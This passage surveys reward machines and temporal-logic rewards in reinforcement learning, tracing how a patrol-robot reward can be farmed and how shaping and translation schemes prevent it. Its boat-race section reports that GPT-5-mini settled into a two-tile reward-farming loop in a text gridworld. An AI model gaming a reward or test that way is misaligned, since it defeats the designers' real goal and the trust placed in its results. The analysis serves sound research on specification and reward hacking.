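The hierarchical method splits the task into *options*, small policies that each try to bring about one transition of the machine. A second policy chooses which option to run. In the lap task, one option runs to the far point and another runs back. Each option gets its bonus and ends on arrival, so what happens next doesn't affect its training. The robot therefore learns to arrive at full speed, and it overshoots by a few steps while braking before it turns round. The CRM agent learns values that account for rewards after the turn, so it slows down before reaching it.

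Options that take the robot into each room by the quickest route, regardless of where it must go next, would also slow a patrol in any building where that route ends at a bad place to leave from. In our corridor each room is a single tile, so the robot would lose no time by using them.

CRM doesn't always perform best. In a second HalfCheetah task, the robot had to run through a chain of points to a distant one, F, and received a reward of 1,000 only when it reached F. The hierarchical method did best, reaching F in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. An untrained robot almost never reaches F, so CRM rarely has a rewarded step to reuse in the other machine states. The patrol is more like the lap task, because a robot that wanders the corridor will enter D fairly often.

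### What a finite machine cannot track

A reward machine's only memory is its current state, so it can distinguish only as many kinds of history as it has states. It can express rewards that depend on history through *regular expressions*, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. The patrol is such a pattern because the ring of states has to track progress within a lap but does not have to record how many laps came before.

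A reward machine cannot keep an unbounded count. For example, it cannot require the robot to enter B exactly as many times as it entered A, whatever that number is, and then go to C for a reward. If the machine has n states, then among the histories with 1, 2, and so on up to n + 1 entries into A, two must leave it in the same state. Call their numbers of entries i and j. The machine treats the two histories alike from then on, so if i entries into B and a visit to C earn the reward after the first, they also earn it after the second, where they shouldn't. If the count can be capped, say at ten, the designer can add enough states to track it.

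*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) removes the cap on counting by adding counters. In the paper's example, an agent has to observe A some number of times, then B, and then C as many times as it observed A. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. But the agent's policy now has to take the counter values into account, which can make the learning problem much larger.

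*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, a list in which the machine can read and change only the top entry. A stack suits tasks such as finding a treasure in a maze and returning by exactly the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes the moves one by one on the way out. An agent that could see only the top entry learned this task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. Agents with a counting machine had to encode the whole route as a number, and at best they learned the smallest maze. This comparison favours the stack because stacks are good at retracing routes. On the A-B-C counting task, the best agent of each type did about equally well.

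Counters and stacks are harder to use in endless tasks because they can keep growing forever, which gives the product infinitely many states. A policy that sees only the top few stack entries stays finite. The plain ring avoids the problem because it has four states no matter how many laps are completed.

An ordinary reward machine can enforce a fixed deadline, such as "reach B within 30 steps of A", but it needs extra states to count the steps. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines to handle deadlines, and extends the counterfactual method to these timed machines.

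### From formulas to machines

Designers can generate a reward machine from a formal specification instead of drawing it by hand. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) translates several formal languages into reward machines. The designer writes pairs (r : φ), each of which gives reward r at every step where the history so far satisfies φ. The translation turns each φ into a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine that accepts or rejects finite sequences. The reward machine runs these automata in parallel and gives the corresponding r whenever one enters an accepting state.

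The combined machine may need as many states as the product of the automata's sizes. For the temporal logics, the size of each automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula in the worst case, although the researchers point to tools that work well in practice.

The method accepts regular expressions, versions of temporal logic for finite sequences or for the past, and the safety and guarantee (or "co-safe") properties of LTL. The unordered patrol formula is neither a safety nor a guarantee property, since no finite history can show that it is satisfied or violated. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* rates reward machines as less expressive than LTL in this sense. The ring and the Büchi counter have the same states and transitions, but the ring has no condition on the infinite run as a whole.

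What a designer *can* translate is a description of the moment when a lap closes. Write ¬A for any label without A, * for "any number of times, possibly none", and ⁺ for "one or more times". The histories that end with the ring closing are then

((¬A)* A (¬B)* B (¬C)* C (¬D)* D)⁺

If this expression carries a reward of 1, the translation gives an automaton with the four waiting states and a fifth reached when a lap is completed. The same future behavior earns the same rewards from the fifth state as from state 1, so the two can merge, which leaves the original ring. The resulting machine rewards each lap but doesn't require another. A robot that completes ten laps and then parks permanently keeps its ten points, even though its run violates the patrol formula.

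## Does the machine's memory separate the patrol from a farming loop?

If we track only tiles, the patrol and the shuffle at A's door are both loops that can earn reward forever. In the product, a behaviour is a loop only if it returns to the same tile and the same machine state. This requirement changes which loops can earn reward.

### Which loops can earn reward

The table compares average reward per step on the 20-tile ring under the Markov reward of one point per room entry and under the patrol machine.

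| Repeated behaviour | Steps per round | One point per room entry | Patrol machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In and out of A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Back and forth between A and B | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Up and back (A B C D C B) | 30 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| Clockwise patrol | 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The shuffle earns nothing from the patrol machine, and neither does the robot that ignores C and D.

This holds for every loop in the product, not only for these four behaviours. A loop is any stretch of behaviour that ends on the tile and in the machine state where it began. At each step the machine either stays in its current state or moves to the next one round the ring, so it can return to its starting state only by not moving at all or by going all the way round, perhaps several times. The only transition with a reward is the one from state 4 to state 1, so in any loop with positive reward the machine must have moved,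 and therefore gone all the way round. Each time round requires a label containing A, a later one containing B, then C, then D, starting from whichever room the machine was waiting for. The loop's total reward is the number of times the machine went round.

The argument does not depend on the tiles, so it holds in any building. No Markov reward can favour the patrol when all four rooms open off one central tile. In that layout, the machine gives 0 for repeating any single trip and one point for the four trips together, or 0.125 per step if each trip takes two steps. The machine advances at most one state per step, so a full cycle through its states takes at least four steps, and no robot in any building can average more than 0.25 per step.

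A designer can run the same check on other simple reward machines. Every loop in the product traces a closed path through the machine, and every closed path breaks up into simple cycles, which visit no machine state twice. The loop's reward is the sum of the rewards on those cycles. So for a small machine, the designer can list the cycles and see which ones give reward, without knowing anything about the building. The patrol machine has a waiting cycle at each of its four states, each with reward 0, and one full circle through all four, with reward 1.

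The check is useful because edits that are harmless alone can combine badly. Suppose the designer splits the point into four, so that each advance round the ring gives a reward of 0.25. The full circle is still worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. Sending the machine back to state 1 after a wrong-order visit would, on its own, add new cycles that give no reward. With both edits, the cycle from state 1 to state 2 and back gives 0.25. The robot can collect it by walking back and forth between A and D, which takes ten steps and averages 0.025 per step. In our corridor the patrol still earns twice that. If D were on the tile next to A, the loop would take two steps and average 0.125 per step, and the robot would farm it.

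### The boat race is a reward machine too

The patrol machine excludes the shuffle because its designer gave it the right four states, which the definition of a reward machine doesn't require. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With only one machine state, every loop of environment states is also a loop in the product, so the extra condition excludes nothing.

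One example is the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems. The race reduces the CoastRunners game to a track of eight tiles around a wall. Four of the tiles have arrows pointing clockwise, and the agent gets a reward of 3 each time it enters one of them moving clockwise. A lap takes eight steps and earns 12. Stepping on and off one arrow tile for eight steps also earns 12, without any progress round the track. This reward depends only on the current step, so it is a one-state reward machine.

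Agents trained on the arrow reward in the boat race discover the loop by themselves, so *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which needed well-behaved agents as a starting point, had to train them on the hidden measure of progress. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the track without stating the goal. GPT-5-mini also settled into a loop, of two tiles, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

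*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests one explanation for the problem, which is that the reward "is not potential shaped". That explains why a short loop can yield a net gain in reward, but making the reward potential-shaped wouldn't be a complete fix. If the arrow reward came entirely from potentials on the tiles, a lap would earn no more than stepping back and forth, because both return to the same tile. The suite's own performance measure adds a point for clockwise motion and subtracts one for anticlockwise motion, so it works because every step back cancels a step forward. It isn't a difference of potentials on the tiles either, since a clockwise lap has a positive total.

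That measure is also a Markov reward, so it can be written as a one-state reward machine. On this track, then, one single-state machine rewards farming and another doesn't. Adding states doesn't guarantee that a machine won't reward farming, either. If a designer copied the reward for entering any room into all four states of the patrol machine, the shuffle would earn 0.5 per step again. The machine would still track the patrol, but its reward would no longer depend on which state it was in.

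### Same labels, same verdict

The second limit applies even to the patrol machine with its proper rewards. If two runs produce the same label sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, …, perhaps in different parts of the building or in different buildings, every LTL formula has the same truth value on both, because its truth depends only on that sequence. Every Büchi automaton also accepts both or neither, since the labels determine which runs of the automaton are possible.

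A simple reward machine starts both runs in u₀. If it is in the same state uᵢ in both runs after i labels, then its next state δᵤ(uᵢ, wᵢ) and reward δᵣ(uᵢ, wᵢ) are also the same in both. By induction, the states and rewards agree at every step, however many states the machine has.

General reward machines are a partial exception. Their reward functions can depend directly on the environment step (s, a, s′), as the force penalty in the cheetah task does, so they may reward two such runs differently even though the machine goes through the same states in both. For rewards that come from formulas, Camacho and colleagues include the restriction in the definition by applying the formula to the labels of the agent's history rather than to the history itself.

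Suppose each room has a door sensor, and the ranges of all four sensors overlap on one tile. A robot standing there makes A, B, C and D true at every step. A moves the machine from state 1 to state 2, B moves it to state 3 on the next step, and so on, so the machine completes its cycle every four steps. The robot gets a reward of 0.25 per step without moving, which is the highest rate possible with this machine and five times the rate of the patrol.

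The formulas also fail to rule out the farming loop. The loop satisfies the unordered patrol formula because all four propositions are true infinitely often. It also satisfies the ordered patrol formula, because the rule for A forbids C and D only before the next B, and B is already true. Even the strict template G(A → X(¬A U B)) holds, because B is true at the next step, before the ban on A can take effect.

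The designer can exclude this trick by requiring that no two room propositions are ever true together. But if the sensors' ranges meet instead of overlapping, so that four tiles in a small square each trigger a different sensor, the robot can walk round the square, produce A, B, C, D in four steps and again earn 0.25 per step. The designer can rule this out too, for instance by requiring four steps with an empty label between rooms, as on a real lap. The robot can still step off A's tile, spend four steps just outside the square, and then step onto B's tile. If it continues this way, its label sequence is identical to that of a real patrol, so by the argument above, no further formula or larger simple machine can separate the two.

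At that point the designer has to change the labels. A sensor on the far wall of each room, out of range from the hall, would give the fake and real patrols different label sequences, and the original four states would then be enough. Sensors that sometimes report the wrong room raise further problems. The product argument is therefore only about labels. A loop that earns reward has made the four propositions true in order, but whether the robot patrolled depends on what those propositions detect.

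### What shaping does to a loop

Even when the labels are right, anyone who looks for farming loops by adding up rewards has to be careful about potential-based shaping. The potential Φ can depend on the machine state as well as the tile, so let x stand for a product state. Suppose a loop starts at x₀ and returns there after m steps. Its discounted shaping reward is

Σ γᵏ [γΦ(xₖ₊₁) − Φ(xₖ)] = γᵐΦ(xₘ) − Φ(x₀) = −(1 − γᵐ)Φ(x₀),

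where k runs from 0 to m − 1. Every potential in the middle of the loop appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. The last step uses xₘ = x₀.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the total is zero. With discounting, the total is positive whenever Φ(x₀) is negative, but it depends only on the starting point and the length of the loop. If the robot repeats the loop forever, the total approaches −Φ(x₀), as it does if the robot patrols or stands still instead. Klassen states the general result that shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by −Φ of that state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

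Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any transition at every step. They then find the highest discounted total reward v(u) from each machine state u and set Φ = −v(u).

Their worked example is a coffee delivery task with γ = 0.9. The robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and taking it to an office, and stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1.0 once it has it, and 0 in both terminal states. These potentials give the following shaped rewards.

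| Event | Before coffee | With coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting one step | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Getting the coffee | 0 | – |
| Breaking a decoration | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Delivering the coffee | – | 2.0 |

Delivering the coffee is still the best policy after shaping, even though the robot now gets 0.09 for each step it waits before getting coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. A robot that waits forever before getting coffee collects 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.9² + …, which sums to 0.9. A robot that breaks a decoration at once gets 0.9 and then nothing, and one that waits for a while before breaking a decoration also collects 0.9 in total. All of these were worth 0 under the original reward, so shaping has added 0.9 to each. Shaping also adds 0.9 to the value of a delivery on step n, which was originally 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so delivering is still worth more than any way of failing.

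Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for reaching a bad terminal state is unfortunate. They can't remove it by giving good and bad terminal states different potentials, because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

The potential at the end of a run also matters for tasks that never end, because training is still split into episodes. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must also be zero where a time limit cuts a run short. Otherwise, the return from a run of N steps includes a leftover term, γᴺΦ(x_N), which depends on where the robot stopped. With γ = 0.9, this term is negligible after 100 steps but not after ten.

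### Waiting on the patrol

The same calculation for the patrol machine gives four equations. Advancing from states 1, 2 and 3 pays nothing, so v(1) = γv(2), v(2) = γv(3) and v(3) = γv(4). Closing the ring pays 1, so v(4) = 1 + γv(1). Substituting gives v(4) = 1/(1 − γ⁴). With γ = 0.9, the potentials and shaped rewards are:

| Machine state | v | Φ | Reward for waiting | Reward for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
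| 1 (waits for A) | 2.12 | −2.12 | 0.212 | 0 |
| 2 (waits for B) | 2.36 | −2.36 | 0.236 | 0 |
| 3 (waits for C) | 2.62 | −2.62 | 0.262 | 0 |
| 4 (waits for D) | 2.91 | −2.91 | 0.291 | 2 |

"Waiting" here means any step that leaves the machine in the same state, so it includes walking along the corridor and shuffling at A's door.

A natural test for farming is to flag every loop in the product that earns positive reward without closing the ring. Under the shaped reward, this test flags the shuffle even though patrolling is worth more. Once the robot has entered A, the machine is in state 2, and each further step in or out of the room earns 0.236. From that point, shuffling forever is worth 2.36 in total, while patrolling is worth 2.62. The difference of 0.26 is what the patrol was worth before shaping, when the shuffle was worth nothing.

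Averages per step are even less reliable. If the corridor is doubled to 40 tiles, with the rooms ten steps apart, a lap contains nine waiting steps in each machine state. Those steps earn a total of 9 and closing the ring adds 2, so a lap averages 11/40, or 0.275, per step. A robot that stands still in state 4 averages 0.291. Completing laps is still optimal with the discounting the agent uses, but somebody comparing these averages would conclude that the robot should stop just before finishing a lap.

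The sign of the reward for waiting is arbitrary. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state shifts every shaped reward between those states by another constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. If we add 3 to each potential in the table, every shaped reward falls by 0.3, and the reward for waiting is then between −0.09 and −0.01 per step. If we use Φ = +v rather than −v, the reward for waiting is between −0.29 and −0.21, and every advance, including the one that closes the ring, has a reward of exactly 0. A search for loops with positive reward would then find none, so it would miss the patrol too.

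The test works if it uses the reward from before shaping. If only the shaped rewards are available, the tester can subtract −(1 − γᵐ)Φ(x₀) from a loop's discounted total. For two steps of the shuffle from state 2, the total is 0.236 + 0.9 × 0.236, or about 0.45, and the amount to subtract is the same, so the result is zero. For a lap of the patrol on the original ring, the result is the discounted point for reaching D.

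The choice of potential still matters during learning. Müller and Kudenko show that the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial estimate. If all estimates start at 0, waiting on the patrol immediately looks better than before, while advancing from state 1 does not. An agent that mostly repeats whatever looks best will therefore tend to wait at first. Φ = +v is more helpful because it makes waiting look worse from the start.

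Some evidence suggests that such differences matter in practice. *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents under safety constraints, compared the automatic method with a potential that counts the transitions left in the automaton. In its grid-world test, the automatic potentials slightly destabilised learning, and the agent converged to a suboptimal policy. The transition count made learning more stable and led to an optimal policy.

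### A rule that leaves room for the patrol

The strict rule from *ViStep-RL* allows no loop to earn net reward. A patrol lap returns the agent to the same tile and the same machine state, so it is a loop even in the product of the environment and the reward machine. The patrol therefore earns no net reward unless the rule makes an exception for it.

Some rules avoid the problem by rewarding each achievement only once. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards for intermediate states that the agent can't revisit within an episode. In the game Pacman, for example, each food pellet can be eaten only once. After 1,000 training episodes on a small version of the game, agents given a reward of 1 per pellet won 78 percent of games, compared with 0.6 percent for agents rewarded only for winning or losing. But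 when agents also received a point for every step they survived, they won only 12.9 percent of games even after 2,500 episodes, because they concentrated on dodging the ghost. Like the 0.09 in the coffee task, this survival bonus rewards waiting, but it doesn't come from a potential, so it could change which policy is best.

A once-per-episode limit on rewards is sensible in Pacman, where the task is to clear the board. On a patrol, it would allow only one rewarded visit to each room, however long the robot kept going.

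Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, relax the limit in the right place. Their method, CyclER, rewards progress through a Büchi automaton and keeps a record of the transitions the agent has taken. Each transition can earn reward only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, at which point the record is wiped and everything can earn again. For a cycle of four transitions, each is worth a quarter. (If the automaton has several routes to acceptance, the method scores each stretch of behaviour against all of them and uses the one with the highest total.)

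This would repair the machine that gave a reward of 0.25 per advance and returned to state 1 after a mistake. The robot would earn 0.25 once for walking from A to D and back, then nothing more until it completed a lap. The reasoning is close to the original argument about the ring. Between visits to an accepting state, the record can only grow, and every reward adds a new entry to it. A loop that earns reward and ends with the same record must therefore have cleared the record, which happens only at an accepting state. The agent has to observe the record for this to work, which makes the product larger.

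Shah and colleagues tested CyclER on tasks that combine an endless patrol with a separate reward. In the simplest, the agent should keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one, and it gets a small bonus for entering purple regions scattered around the map. Agents that earned the patrol reward only at accepting states collected an average bonus of 103 but never completed a round. Agents trained with CyclER collected 45 and completed two rounds per run on average. In two harder robot simulations, a version of CyclER that also rewarded getting closer to the next target averaged 1.8 and 2.6 visits to an accepting state, while agents rewarded only at accepting states again had none. Two rounds are far from an endless patrol, but the agents did learn to start again after finishing one.

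The exception can be written as a general rule that, before any shaping, no loop in the product may have a positive total reward unless it includes a *designated* transition. A simple reward machine satisfies this rule in every building if no cycle has a positive total reward once the designated transitions are deleted. For the patrol machine, the designated transition is the one from state 4 to state 1. Without it, the ring becomes a chain, and the only remaining cycles are the four waiting cycles, which give no reward. The machine with both edits fails this test because the cycle between states 1 and 2 still gives a total reward of 0.25.

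The designer must choose the designated transitions, since nothing in the building or the reward identifies them. For a specification in temporal logic, the choice is implicit in the formula, and translating the formula to a Büchi automaton turns it into accepting transitions. Either way, the rule enforces whatever choice the designer made. In the one-state machine that rewards every room entry, a designer could designate the entries themselves. No rewarded cycle would remain after deleting them, so the machine would satisfy the rule, and the robot could keep stepping in and out of room A for half a point per step.

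## What happens when a learner is trained on "infinitely often"?

A reinforcement learner improves its policy using numerical rewards it receives as it acts. To train a robot on GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C ∧ GF D, the designer has to translate the automaton's acceptance condition into rewards. In a good translation, any policy that maximizes expected reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

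### One point per accepting transition

The obvious translation gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for all others. For the four-state counter, this produces the patrol machine. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a general version in 2014, using Rabin automata. For a chosen pair (B, G), the agent gets a positive reward for transitions in G and a penalty for transitions in B. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then every reward-maximising policy does too, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues disproved this claim with two small grid worlds.

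In one example, the robot must keep returning to green cells and never enter a blue one. In the starting cell, a safe action guarantees success and a risky one succeeds with probability p. The risky action lets the robot take accepting transitions twice as often as the safe one if it succeeds, but none from then on if it fails. So when p is between 1/2 and 1, the risky action has the higher average reward, even though it is less likely to satisfy the specification.

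The patrol machine has the same flaw. Suppose a service passage links the four rooms and cuts a lap from 20 steps to ten. The first time the robot uses the passage, there is a 40 percent chance that the floor collapses and traps it for good, but if the floor holds that time, it will never collapse. The long way round has satisfaction probability 1 and averages 0.05 points per step. The passage has satisfaction probability 0.6 but averages 0.06 points, so a robot trained to maximize points will use it. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because a policy that maximizes discounted reward then also maximizes average reward.

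The other counterexample concerns the choice of Rabin pair. A robot has to settle permanently in either of two cells and must never enter a forbidden one. Its only way to move sends it to one of two neighbouring cells at random. Moving once and staying wherever it lands always works. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the two acceptable cells, so a robot trained on one pair keeps moving if it lands in the other acceptable cell, and risks entering the forbidden one. If both directions are equally likely, it succeeds only two times in three. Hahn and colleagues avoid this problem by using limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have a single set of accepting transitions.

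### Ending the run at random

Their own translation starts from the product and adds a final state t. The designer picks a number ζ (zeta) slightly below 1. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise goes where it went before. Reaching t ends the run and gives the only reward, which is 1. Without discounting, a policy's expected reward is therefore its probability of reaching t.

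A run that takes n accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If the accepting transitions never stop, this probability rises to 1, no matter how far apart they are. The long way is now worth 1 and the service passage 0.6, so the robot takes the long way. A small error remains because a run can still reach t if its accepting transitions eventually stop. The table shows this error for a run with 20 accepting transitions.

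| ζ | 20 accepting transitions, then none | Accepting transitions forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 1 |

Hahn and colleagues prove that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the satisfaction probability. The probability of reaching t is never lower than the satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. It is enough to consider policies that always choose the same action in the same product state. There are finitely many of these, so f has a largest value and there is a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once ζ is so close to 1 that (1 − ζ)f is smaller than this gap for every policy, a policy that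 doesn't maximise the satisfaction probability can't maximise the probability of reaching t.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. To see what happens in practice, Hahn and colleagues built a 41-state environment called "deferred", in which the agent makes only one choice. Action a leads down a chain with accepting transitions throughout to a component that has none, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Action b leads down a chain without accepting transitions to a component that has them, so the probability is 1.

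They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. When ζ was low, the learner rated both actions equally, and mixing them gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimate for action a fell until the learner could tell the actions apart, and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for action a reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. The theorem still holds, since action b is better at every ζ, but the margin can be tiny. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, for example, the two values differ by less than one millionth.

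A ζ very close to 1 creates a different problem by making the reward rare. With ζ = 0.9999, a patrolling robot completes 10,000 laps on average, or 200,000 steps, before it receives any reward.

A lower ζ can be more useful than the exact objective. In the building where room D's door jams permanently on 1 percent of visits, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0, so the robot has no reason to patrol. With ζ = 0.99, each visit to D that closes the counter has a 1 percent chance of ending the run with a reward before the door can jam. A patrolling robot then gets an average reward of about 0.5, compared with 0 for one that never moves. At ζ = 0.9999, the average reward for patrolling is only about 0.01.

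Even correct values don't always identify a good policy. On the ring, the robot can start patrolling at any time, so every action in every product state has value 1, including staying put. A robot that breaks ties badly could therefore stand still forever. Hahn and colleagues describe a one-state version of this problem, and their tool, Mungojerrie, handles it by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value. On our ring, this would make the robot wander randomly. It would satisfy the unordered patrol formula with probability 1, but it would close the counter only once every 450 steps on average, compared with every 20 for clockwise laps.

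On all 21 test models, including both counterexamples, the learned satisfaction probabilities agreed with those from a model checker, a program that computes them from a full description of the environment.

### Discounting and average reward

Alper Bozkurt and colleagues published a related translation in 2020 that uses two discount factors. As Alur, Bansal and colleagues describe it in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ at each accepting state and discounts what follows by γ₁. All other states give no reward and use a discount factor γ₂ that is closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, n visits to accepting states would earn a total of 1 − γ₁ⁿ, so γ₁ has the same effect as ζ. Alur and colleagues also show that discounting by different amounts in different states is equivalent to giving some states a chance of ending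 the run.

Keeping γ₂ below 1 breaks the ties on the ring, because slower laps are then worth less. With γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.9999 and a start one full lap before the first reward, circling clockwise is worth about 0.84 and circling anticlockwise about 0.63.

But rewarding speed can also make the service passage worth more than the safe route again. If the passage's floor holds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6, the passage is worth about 0.87 and the safe route 0.84. Raising γ₂ to 0.99999 restores the right order, with 0.98 for the safe route and 0.94 for the passage. If the floor held with probability 0.999, γ₂ would have to be higher still. So a safe choice of γ₂ depends on the probability that the floor holds, which the learner doesn't know. Alur and colleagues point out that, for both translations, good values of ζ and the discount factors always exist but depend on the environment's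 transition probabilities, so in practice people pick a large default and hope it is large enough.

These methods were also designed for training in episodes, with the robot returning to its starting point now and then. A guard robot in a real building may have to learn in one uninterrupted run. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, whose journal version appeared in March 2026, give a method for this case. It requires two conditions:

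- The environment must be *communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The specification must be an *absolute liveness* property, which means that adding any finite stretch of behaviour to the front of a satisfying run leaves it satisfying.

The unordered patrol meets the second condition because nothing the robot does in its first hour can rule out an endless patrol afterwards, but the ordered patrol doesn't, because one step from A straight to D violates it permanently. A designer could instead require that the robot *eventually* begin an ordered patrol and keep to it.

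The agent again gets a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. It can also reset the automaton to its starting state at any time, for a penalty, without moving the robot. The reset matters for formulas like FG A ∨ FG ¬A, where the agent has to guess whether the robot will end up inside room A or outside it. Without a reset, an agent that has guessed "inside" can never try "outside" in the same run.

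The learning algorithm, *differential Q-learning*, has no discount factor. It keeps a running estimate r̄ of the average reward per step and measures each reward against it:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r − r̄ + max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here s and s′ are product states, and the bracketed term also adjusts r̄. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification, provided the penalty is large enough and the learning process meets standard conditions.

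Giving one point per accepting transition failed in the service passage example, and it works here only because the first condition excludes environments like that one. The building isn't communicating because the robot can't get back to the corridor once the floor has collapsed. In a communicating environment, where every mistake can be undone, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, a policy with the highest average reward keeps taking accepting transitions forever, and the remaining differences in reward only affect how quickly the robot completes its laps.

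The proof covers policies that choose each action from the current product state alone. A robot with unlimited memory could collect the same average reward on FG A by staying in room A for one step, leaving and resetting, then returning for two steps, then three, and so on. The penalties become so rare that they no longer affect the average, but the robot never settles in A.

To compare the methods without restarts, Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and test problem, and trained for 10 million steps on each. On many problems, no combination succeeded with the ζ method or with two discount factors. The average-reward method had at least one fully successful combination on every problem, though many of its combinations also failed. When they let the older methods restart and tuned all the settings by hand, training times were broadly similar. On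 a 25-state grid, the average-reward method took 0.6 seconds and the others about 1, while on a 1,296-state grid it took 16 seconds and the others about 3.

### Can a translation be exact?

Each of these methods needs a number, such as ζ or the penalty for a reset, whose safe range depends on the unknown environment. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted rewards can do without such a number, even for a formula as simple as F A and even if the reward may depend on the whole history. For any discount factor, however close to 1, there is an environment where the certain route to A is so slow that a quicker but less reliable route earns more discounted reward.

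Average reward can handle F A, but it fails for GF A if the reward machine reads only labels. A correct machine must give a higher average when A is true at every step than when A is never true, or a robot that can choose between the two may choose wrongly. A robot that visits A once, stays away for m steps, and repeats this forever satisfies GF A. But if m is very large, the machine spends nearly all its time reading labels without A, so the average is hardly higher than if the robot never visited. The robot might instead have the option of a gamble that puts it in room A forever with high probability, such as 0.99, and in a dead end otherwise. If m is large enough and the probability is close enough to 1, the gamble has a higher expected average, although only the repeated visits are certain to satisfy GF A. This argument works against any finite machine, because such a machine has only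 finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest difference between its averages when A is always true and when A is never true.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine could succeed if the designer built it for one environment's states and actions without knowing the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can. The machine records which transitions the agent has seen so far in the product. It uses these to compute loops that would satisfy the formula, with one prescribed action in each state. While the agent follows the prescribed actions, it earns 1 at every step, whether or not that step is accepting. If it deviates, it earns 0 until it finds a transition the machine hasn't recorded.

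In the building with the service passage, a robot on the long route earns 1 per step once the machine recognises its loop. A robot in the passage can earn no more than that, so lap speed no longer matters. Under this reward, a policy's average never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the best average equals the best satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average is therefore also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

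An exact translation requires an enormous machine, with a separate state for every set of transitions that the agent might have seen. Our ring has 76 reachable product states and three actions, so there are 228 transitions and 2²²⁸ possible sets, or about 4 × 10⁶⁸. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, the machine needs only the automaton's states and one more. The reward is also odd, because the machine computes the loop and then rewards the agent for following it.

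The paper adds a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore optimal, but the algorithm does not indicate when it has reached that round. The result answers another question that Alur and colleagues had raised, by showing that a learner can find optimal policies for every LTL formula in the limit.

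### What finite training can guarantee

In practice, somebody has to stop the training and deploy the robot. A common standard for a guarantee at that point is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of training steps may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner isn't given them.

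Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when its truth can always be determined from a fixed number of initial steps. A ∧ X A is learnable because its truth depends only on the first two steps. F A, G A, GF A, FG A and both patrol formulas are not learnable in this sense.

Their proof uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. Suppose the robot starts in a lobby with two stuck doors, and each push opens a door with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In building 1, the left door leads to the ring corridor and the right door to a storeroom with no way out. In building 2, the doors are swapped. In both buildings, a robot that keeps pushing the correct door will get through eventually, so the best satisfaction probability is 1.

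1. Until a door has opened, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings. It has pushed doors and stayed in the lobby.
2. Whatever policy it has learned by then, that policy can't be near-optimal in both buildings, since favouring the left door is right in one and wrong in the other. In at least one of them, the learner's chance of having a near-optimal policy is therefore at most one half.
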